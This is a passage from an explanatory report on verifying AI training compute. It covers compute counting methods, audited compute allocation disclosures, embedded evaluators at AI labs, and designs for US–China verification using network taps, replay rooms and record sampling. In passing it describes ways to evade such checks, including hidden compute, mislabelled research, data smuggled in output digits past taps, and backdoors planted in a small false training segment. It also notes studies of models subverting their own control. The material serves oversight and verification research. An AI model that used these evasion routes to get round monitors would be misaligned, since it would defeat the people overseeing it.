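The Commission describes two methods of counting. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips N, the time in seconds L, the chips' peak speed H, and the fraction of that speed they actually achieve, U:

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

The architecture method doesn't involve the chips. For many dense language models with P weights, trained on D tokens, the total is about

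$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

When developers use more than one type of chip, the Commission tells them to average the peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type. It also asks for the average utilisation but does not specify how to weight it, and the choice can affect the result.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion weights on 16 trillion tokens, using 4,000 A100s and 4,000 H100s for eight weeks. The Commission's examples use peak speeds of 300 trillion operations per second for the A100 and 989 trillion for the H100. Suppose also that the A100s achieve 50 percent of their peak and the H100s 35 percent, perhaps because the H100s spend more time waiting for data.

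One defensible convention is to calculate the work of each chip type separately and add the results. Eight weeks is about 4.84 million seconds, so the total is

$$4000 \times 4.84\times10^{6} \times (300 \times 0.50 + 989 \times 0.35)\times 10^{12} \approx 9.6 \times 10^{24}$$

The other way is to put the averages into the Commission's formula. The average peak speed is 644.5 trillion and the average utilisation across all chips is 42.5 percent, which gives 1.06 × 10²⁵. This total is 10 percent higher and over the threshold, although the run is the same.

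The first figure is better. A plain average is too high because it gives the A100s' high utilisation as much weight as the H100s' low utilisation, although the H100s provide most of the capacity. Weighting utilisation by peak capacity removes the discrepancy. If the faster chips had been busier, the plain average would have been too low.

Other choices can move the total further:

| Method | Total operations |
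|---|---|
| Each chip type separately | 9.6 × 10²⁴ |
| One average speed and one plain average utilisation | 1.06 × 10²⁵ |
| Six operations per weight per token | 9.6 × 10²⁴ |
| The same, plus a repeated forward pass | 1.28 × 10²⁵ |
| Each type separately, with the wrong peak speed for the H100 | 1.63 × 10²⁵ |

The fourth row includes forward-pass values that some training software recalculates to save memory. The Commission does not require developers to count this recalculation. But a utilisation figure taken from the chip's own counters will include it, so the developer has to know how its monitoring software defines "utilisation".

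In the last row, the developer measures utilisation against the H100's ordinary BF16 peak but then multiplies by a higher peak speed, which counts the H100s' work twice. This mistake would be easy to make. The H100's peak speed roughly doubles in FP8. It also doubles for matrices in which two of every four entries are zero, and chip makers often advertise this higher "sparse" figure.

The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its number format. This makes the architecture method simple, since a 4-bit run and a 16-bit run of the same model have the same total. The hardware method is harder to apply to a run that mixes formats, because no single peak speed applies to the whole run.

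An auditor should ask for both the hardware-based count and the architecture-based count. In this example they agree at 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which supports calculating each type of hardware separately rather than using an average. The architecture-based count is a useful check when the hardware is mixed because it needs only the model's size and the number of tokens. However, both counts can be wrong if the developer leaves the same synthetic data out of each.

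The public can rarely do this check. *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and found that few developers disclose much about their training hardware.

### Compute allocation disclosures

A threshold applies to one model at a time, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, wants companies to account for all their computing. In November 2026 it proposed "verified compute allocation disclosures" as a first step towards deliberately slowing AI development. Each company would regularly publish how much of its computing goes to making models more capable, serving customers, safety work and other uses, and an independent auditor would check the figures.

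Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the steps:

1. The company logs every job, with the user, type of chip, chip-hours and time. For research jobs it also records the code, the datasets, and any further jobs or AI agents that the job started.
2. It converts the chip-hours to a common unit, such as the equivalent number of H100-hours.
3. It classifies each job by whether it makes models more capable, using AI and human reviewers, and estimates how much hardware stood idle.
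4. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its conversion ratios, an estimate of the error, and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research.
5. A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure.

In their example, capabilities work takes 66 percent of the company's computing before the slowdown and 20 percent during it.

Publishing the conversion ratios is sensible because the choice of ratio can greatly change these shares. A company might use equal numbers of H100-hours for capabilities research and A100-hours to serve customers. By peak speed, an A100 counts as 0.30 of an H100, so research takes 77 percent of the computing. But generating text often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. By that measure, an 80 GB A100 counts as about 0.61 of an H100, and research takes 62 percent. Both ratios are defensible, and a company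 under pressure to report a low share for research would have a reason to prefer the second.

No single ratio will suit every chip. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* objects that the advertised speeds of different architectures are measured in different units of work, and that the usual measure of memory speed does not suit Groq and Cerebras chips, which have memory built directly into the processor. Outside analysts already use H100-equivalents, as in Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, but an approximate ratio does less harm in an industry estimate than in a legal limit. An auditor could set the ratios in advance for all companies and require the raw hours for each chip type, so that anyone with access could recalculate the shares.

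Spending figures are a poor substitute for chip-hours. Anthropic spent \$8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to its filing for a stock-market listing. Most went to research and development, and the company estimates that less than a third went to serving customers, as Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. These are shares of cost, which will differ from shares of computing if a company pays less per operation on one type of chip than on another. Still, Dean and Larsen would like companies to put their compute disclosures in financial reports, because false statements to investors carry legal penalties.

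Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides the auditor's job into checking that the visible computing follows the claimed allocation and checking that the company has no hidden computing elsewhere. Neither check requires two machines to produce the same numbers. Measuring the chips' electrical current could help with the second check.

Dean and Larsen think the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They worry especially about companies that use computing outside the audited systems or label capabilities research as something else. They also say that "capabilities" is hard to define precisely. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under heavy pressure, but this is an estimate for a system that nobody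 has yet built. In a post of the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) say that they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

An error of 6 percent would also leave room for a lot of training. If the figure means 6 percent of all the company's computing, and the company has the equivalent of a million H100s, then the equivalent of 60,000 H100s is unexplained. At 35 percent utilisation, these could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in two weeks, which is 2.5 times the EU threshold. The disclosures could show that a company had moved most of its computing away from research, but they would not rule out a secret training run.

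### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic says that it cannot publish some information for commercial reasons, such as information about computing and training, and that it is giving evaluators deep access to its information instead. An assessor could therefore be well placed to check a compute total.

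According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood"* (Sizov, 2026), the six METR researchers have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot block METR's findings but can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, including details of model architectures. This could prevent METR from publishing the number of weights, which readers would need to repeat the architecture count. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

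OpenAI has arranged a set of narrower pilots. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) who will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, including whether training encourages this. Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests.

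Critics think OpenAI promised more than it delivered. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot does not meet the pledge.

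A Chinese news brief, TMTPost's *OpenAI brings in four independent institutions for AI safety assessments*, reports that the assessors may consult internal models, source code and training data. These would make up a large part of a training transcript, but replaying the training run would also require checkpoints, a record of the set-up and time on suitable chips.

The aims that Apollo and Transluce describe concern how models behave and how well the company tests them. Checking that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights is a separate task, but it may be worth adding to such arrangements because an assessor on site can avoid the problem of mismatched hardware. The assessor could pick a segment at random and watch the company repeat it on the same type of chip with the same software. For a run with 10-second steps, repeating ten segments of 100 steps would occupy the original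 cluster for less than three hours. The assessor would still have to make sure that the company's machines ran the stated program.

### Which claims need matching numbers

Most of what regulators and auditors ask about today does not require bitwise reproducibility. The table lists common claims and the level of agreement each one needs.

| Claim | Agreement needed | Records needed | What a successful check leaves open |
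|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing for a model | two counts agree within a stated margin | chip-hours by type, speeds, utilisation, model size, tokens | undeclared runs and omitted synthetic data |
| Share of computing spent on research | accounts balance under fixed conversion ratios | logs of all jobs, a full inventory of chips | hidden chips and mislabelled jobs |
| Evaluation score | statistical agreement over repeated tests | final weights, test questions, software settings, number of attempts | how the developer trained the model |
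| Exact data and procedure | a bitwise match, or a tolerance measured for the chips involved | a full transcript that the verifier can replay | segments that the verifier did not replay |

A verifier would gain very little by requiring a bitwise match to check a compute total. The requirement would exclude developers who use nondeterministic kernels, even though their operations are just as easy to count. Replaying a segment of training can still help check the total, but the verifier can do that on any chip that runs the model.

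A developer might show that its reported compute total is correct and its test scores can be reproduced, then present this as evidence that it left a forbidden dataset out of training. This is weak evidence, because replacing one dataset with another of the same size leaves the compute total unchanged and may barely affect the scores.

A company can often reconstruct chip-hours later from invoices and scheduling logs, and anyone with the final weights can repeat a test of the model. But the company usually cannot rebuild a full training transcript, so an auditor who might need one has to ask for it before training starts.

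## Design studies for international agreements

A government cannot fine a rival government for lying about how AI models were trained, as a regulator can fine a company. It also has to assume that the rival's AI companies, auditors and chip makers will help with the deception if their government asks them to.

Plans for states to check each other's training records go back to Shavit's 2023 proposal, which has three parts. Firmware on AI chips occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. An inspector retrieves the snapshots, and the developer has to use the training transcript it kept to explain how those weights came about. Governments track the supply of chips so that nobody can build up a large stock in secret.

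The snapshots connect the transcript to real machines. Without them, a developer could hand over a flawless record of a harmless run while its chips trained something else. Rounding doesn't affect the comparison between a snapshot and its matching checkpoint, because both come from the same chips and should agree to the last bit. Rounding does matter when the inspector repeats the training between two checkpoints. Shavit left that step, a new variant of proof-of-learning, as an open problem.

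### What changes between rivals

Shavit's design depends on firmware that both governments trust. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya advises researchers to give up on achieving such trust in AI chips. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by altering the chemical doping of its silicon during manufacture. This adds no circuits and is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya therefore proposes that each government distrust every processor it did not make.

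The inspected state also has reason to be suspicious, because the verifier could use its equipment to steal model weights, training code or customers' data. Even a short description of a training method can be valuable to a competitor.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that each gain in assurance may expose valuable information, while limiting the exposure leaves uncertainty. Talks on a complete nuclear test ban faced a similar problem in early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and an inspector sent to find out could also spy. Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three on-site inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven. The treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

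A failed replay raises the same difficulty. It can have an innocent cause, and the verifier can often check whether it does only by looking more closely at something the other side wants to hide.

How much hardware differences matter depends on what the agreement limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also at MIRI, propose that the United States and China lead a group of countries in capping the size of training runs and banning dangerous research. Inspectors could check the cap by tracking chips and counting operations, without needing two machines to produce the same numbers. Cankaya expects such totals to be too coarse to stop covert development. Inspectors could not tell from them whether a state runs only approved models or uses an approved model for a prohibited purpose such as fraud. To check rules like these, Cankaya wants evidence that identifies every pass through a model,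 which makes exact replay central.

### Three studies from 2024 and 2025

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concede that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but emphasise that access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place. If a replay fails, for example, an inspector could watch the developer repeat that segment of training on the original machines. This removes the difference in hardware, but the inspector sees more of the site and still depends on machines that the other state controls.

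*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND study by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. A replay would then be one of several pieces of evidence. If each approach had a hypothetical 30 percent chance of exposing a violation, and all six were fully independent, together they would have an 88 percent chance. According to the study, many of the technologies still need to be built or stress-tested.

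*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about how hard verification will be. It considers two approaches to verifiable confidential computing, which would let a state show that a computation followed the rules without exposing its contents. It also argues that investing in verification now can affect which agreements are politically possible later.

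### Network taps and a replay room

Cankaya's draft is the most specific of these designs about numerical mismatch. It assumes that each side is a government working with all its domestic companies, and that each wants to keep any cheating secret. The system would work as follows:

1. A tap on the network link of each group of AI servers copies everything that goes in or out and hashes it. Both governments receive the hashes.
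2. The prover keeps the data, or the means to regenerate it, along with a list of what each stretch of traffic contains.
3. The verifier later picks hashes at random. The prover feeds the matching data into an isolated room inside its own data centre.
4. At least three small clusters repeat the computation. The prover trusts one, the verifier another, and a third party the last.
5. The clusters compare their verdicts. If these agree, a very short result leaves the room over a link that both sides can watch.

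Simple optical parts duplicate the signals, so each side sees exactly what the other receives. These parts contain only glass fibres and no computing logic, so inspectors can examine them under a microscope.

Exact replay closes two loopholes in this design. If the verifier can't reproduce the last digits or exact words of an output, the prover could hide information in them to get it past the tap. The prover could also blame rounding for a discrepancy that came from unreported work. Cankaya therefore requires the prover to avoid atomic additions and record the conditions that determine the arithmetic, such as the chip model and the batch size.

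A challenge can fail in three ways. If the prover cannot produce data that match a hash, the prover fails outright. If the replay gives a different result, the prover may have described its set-up falsely or run a different workload, but the equipment may also have malfunctioned. If the three clusters disagree, nothing leaves the room and the two sides investigate.

Cankaya wants the governments to agree in advance on an investigation procedure that always ends in a finding of either error or malice, but does not specify the procedure because the choice is partly political. If the verifier treats every bug as a violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement. For example, if the system checked five million workloads a day and one honest workload in a million failed, the governments would have five alarms to resolve every day. But the system will not deter cheating if the prover can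 explain away every mismatch.

Disagreements between the clusters also threaten secrecy. A device could be rigged to give a wrong answer, and the resulting delay would leak one bit of information. Cankaya suggests a fixed allowance for such faults. Ordinary rounding disagreements would use up some of that allowance, so the replay software would need to give the same verdict on all three clusters.

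Some parts of this design have been tested, but the whole design has not. Stock exchanges and telecommunications companies already use network taps. Cankaya's emulator reproduced a language model's forward pass bit for bit, but only on NVIDIA chips. No one has yet built a more secure version of the device that strips hidden messages from network traffic. Kimpson's current sensor, which could help find work that bypasses the taps, monitored a single GPU. Cankaya's target is to keep the cost below 10 percent of that of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 percent.

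Training is harder to enclose with network taps than inference. A group of a few hundred accelerators can answer prompts largely on its own, so the links into and out of the group carry mostly text and files. A training run exchanges gradients across the whole cluster, so the verifier would have to either put one perimeter around the cluster or tap internal links, which carry far more data. Cankaya thinks tapping internal links would probably require randomly sampling the light in the fibres, and engineers are still studying whether passive splitters work at those speeds.

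### How many records to check

When a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k at random, the chance of catching at least one is again

$$P=1-(1-p)^k$$

With p = 0.001 and k = 3,200, the chance of missing them all is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 0.04, so P is about 0.96. P does not depend on the total number of records. In Cankaya's example of 200,000 GPUs that answer 17 billion requests a day, 3,200 checks would cover about one request in 5 million.

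By the same formula, if 1,000 checks find no false records, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that at most 0.30 percent of the records are false. After 10,000 clean checks, the limit falls to 0.03 percent. But even 0.1 percent of that fleet's traffic is 17 million requests a day, and Cankaya does not settle how much hidden work would matter.

A state that falsifies a constant share of its inference records must avoid detection every day. If each daily audit has only a 20 percent chance of detecting the falsification, the chance of detection within two weeks is 96 percent. A false segment of training needs to escape detection only once, although the verifier can keep sampling for as long as the prover keeps the records.

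Sampling also takes far more computation for training. A run of 500,000 steps with a checkpoint every 100 steps has 5,000 segments. If one segment is false and the verifier replays k different segments, the chance of finding it is k/5,000. Replaying 50 segments gives a 1 percent chance. A 64 percent chance requires replaying 3,200 segments, which repeats 64 percent of the training, and a 96 percent chance requires replaying 4,800.

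One segment in 5,000 can also do more damage than its share of the run suggests. With batches as large as Open-1B's, 100 steps contain 470 million tokens, more than enough to include the few examples that can plant a backdoor.

Sampling single steps would take less compute, since 3,200 of 500,000 steps is only 0.64 percent of the run. If 500 steps were false, the verifier would have the same 96 percent chance of finding one. But it would need the exact weights and optimizer state before every step it chose. If the prover saves these only every 100 steps, the verifier has to replay about 50 steps on average to reach each chosen one, which brings the compute back up to roughly 30 percent of the run. The chance of detection would also fall to 47 percent if the false stretch were only 100 steps long.

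The memorization tests of Choi and colleagues could help choose segments, because they need only forward passes and could cover every checkpoint. However, they do not detect undeclared data.

All these figures depend on the false work appearing somewhere in the records. Sampling cannot find a training run on chips that the verifier doesn't know about.

### Huawei chips on one side, NVIDIA chips on the other

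Suppose China trains a model on 10,000 Huawei Ascend chips for 500,000 steps of 10 seconds each, and an American team with plenty of NVIDIA GPUs has to check the run. The team wants to replay 50 segments of 100 steps each, or 1 percent of the run.

| Option | What the American team has to trust | Cost | What China has to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on Ascend chips | that the chips hide no shared sabotage | 500 chips for about 12 days | weights and data, inside the replay room |
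| Emulation | its own processors and its model of the chip | about 25 years on one processor for each segment | the same, plus the chip's arithmetic and kernels |
| Reproducible kernels | shared code that both sides can inspect | slower training for the whole run | weights and data, inside the replay room |
| A tolerance | its own GPUs and a measured limit | an ordinary replay, plus calibration | weights and data, inside the replay room |

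The compute figures in the first two rows are rough calculations. Each segment takes about 2,800 chip-hours, so 50 take about 140,000. A cluster of 500 Ascend chips would finish all 50 in 12 days if it could do the work of 10,000 chips without changing the order of addition. Keeping the order the same requires special communication software.

Cankaya proposes a way to replay computations on Ascend chips, even though an American team would have good reason to distrust them. A small, trusted processor gives the untrusted chip the inputs of a computation but withholds the result that the prover claimed, so the chip can't forge a match. The trusted processor then compares the chip's result with the claimed one.

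This works against a chip that skips the calculation, but it would fail if Huawei had built the same hidden behaviour into every chip. For example, the chips might alter their arithmetic whenever a secret pattern appeared in the data. The training chips and the replay chips would then make the same change, and their results would match. The team could reduce this risk by repeating some of the work on its NVIDIA GPUs, because a large change would make the two sets of results differ by more than ordinary rounding does.

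**Emulation.** The team could avoid running Huawei's chips if it knew exactly how they round. Cankaya's draft says that exact replay requires only enough information to reproduce the order of addition, not identical hardware. So far the evidence for this comes only from inference on NVIDIA chips, and no published chip model covers Huawei's Ascend.

The amount of computing that emulation requires is also a serious obstacle. If each Ascend chip performs 120 trillion operations per second, one segment contains about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations. Even at the optimistic speed that Cankaya's earlier estimate assumed for a large server processor, a thousand processors would need nine days to emulate that segment. Emulation could still settle a dispute about one matrix multiplication.

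If both countries used reproducible kernels, software that produces bit-identical results on every chip, the American team could replay the run on its own GPUs. CertiSum has achieved this between AMD and NVIDIA chips in a short 4-bit run, and Gensyn's RepOps offers it but slows computation much more. Neither team reports a match on Ascend, and China would have to accept the slowdown before training started.

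Allowing a tolerance requires the least from the prover during training but leaves the most room for small false changes. The team would first have to measure for itself how far honest Ascend and NVIDIA runs diverge, so it would need some Ascend chips even though it planned to run the replays on NVIDIA GPUs.

A tolerance could also lead to disagreements among the three clusters in the replay room. When a result is close to the limit, two clusters with different chips may produce values on opposite sides of it. If this happened in one check out of 10,000, an audit with 3,200 checks would have a 27 percent chance of at least one disagreement.

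The most practical arrangement is probably to replay training on Ascend chips that have no access to the claimed result, with a tolerance check on NVIDIA GPUs as a backup and emulation only for single disputed operations. The team should pick the replay chips at random from the stock that China uses for training, so that China can't prepare special ones. Nobody has tested this combination. China would also need to be able to check American training, and US export controls could make that difficult if it required NVIDIA's newest chips.

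### Whether to verify inference first

Verification researchers disagree about whether to work on inference before training. *AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project, favours starting with inference. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the United States and China would declare their computing infrastructure, and the whole world would temporarily pause new training runs. Inspectors would probably enforce the pause through inference-only verification, which means checking that monitored chips run only permitted models. Verified training would come after long negotiations.

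Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, cautions against putting most of the technical and political effort into that first stage, though she does not consider inference-only verification useless. She describes an alternative in which verifiers check that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of operations. She calls this arguably more demanding technically, but it would allow some training to continue.

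The numerical evidence supports verifying inference first. Researchers have replayed forward passes exactly and emulated some of them on other machines, but they have not yet emulated the backward pass or the sums across GPUs that training also requires. Checking random samples also takes far less computation for inference than for training.

Reproducing inference also takes much less data than continuing a training run. With fixed weights, the verifier can reproduce an answer from the prompt and a few settings, and a prompt of a million tokens takes about 2 megabytes. To continue training a model with a trillion weights, a developer might need 14 bytes per weight for the working copy, the master copy and the optimizer's averages. That totals 14 terabytes, about 7 million times as much as the prompt. A state that secretly trained on inference machines would have to hide this data somewhere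 between steps.

Cankaya describes a way to check a machine for hidden data. The verifier fills the machine's memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces back. If the machine has to hold all the random data, it has no room for anything else. Cankaya estimates that this check would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their disks.

Good arguments also exist for working on training verification at the same time. Reinforcement learning consists partly of inference, so a state could generate its training answers on monitored chips and update the weights on a smaller, hidden cluster. When a developer keeps only one in ten answers for training, generation takes more than three-quarters of the computing. All of that generation could pass as permitted inference unless the verifier also checked what the answers were for.

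If developers don't keep transcripts or use deterministic kernels now, inspectors will never be able to replay the training of models built in the meantime. A pause that begins with inference-only checks would need some form of training verification before supervised training could resume.

Neither approach is ready. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who writes as a non-expert, thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably require states to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would allow the data centres to reopen. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current protected chips could in principle keep secrets during an inspection, but they typically cannot handle inference for the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes.

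Plan A includes verified training and Lui supports continued work on inference, so the two sides disagree mainly about where to put money and political effort now. It makes sense to build the inference checks first, but developers can start keeping replayable training records without waiting for them.

### Research that both countries could trust

The United States and China could now discuss such checks through an official channel. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the new government talks on AI as a key result of the May 2026 summit in Beijing. It warns that competition over chips and military uses leaves the talks vulnerable to disputes about access, verification and security.

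*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, examines how the two countries could turn broad goals into concrete claims that each can check. It groups the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treats the three as complementary. The paper presents mechanisms of varying maturity rather than a finished system, and calls for more research and testing, and for talks with public authorities and industry.

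They also discuss how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. Chip arithmetic would be a good first topic, because the experiments need no model weights or secret training data. Each country could supply a few accelerators, and both could run the same test sums and short training segments on them. The countries would then have a shared record of how Ascend and NVIDIA chips differ before either had a reason to accuse the other of cheating.
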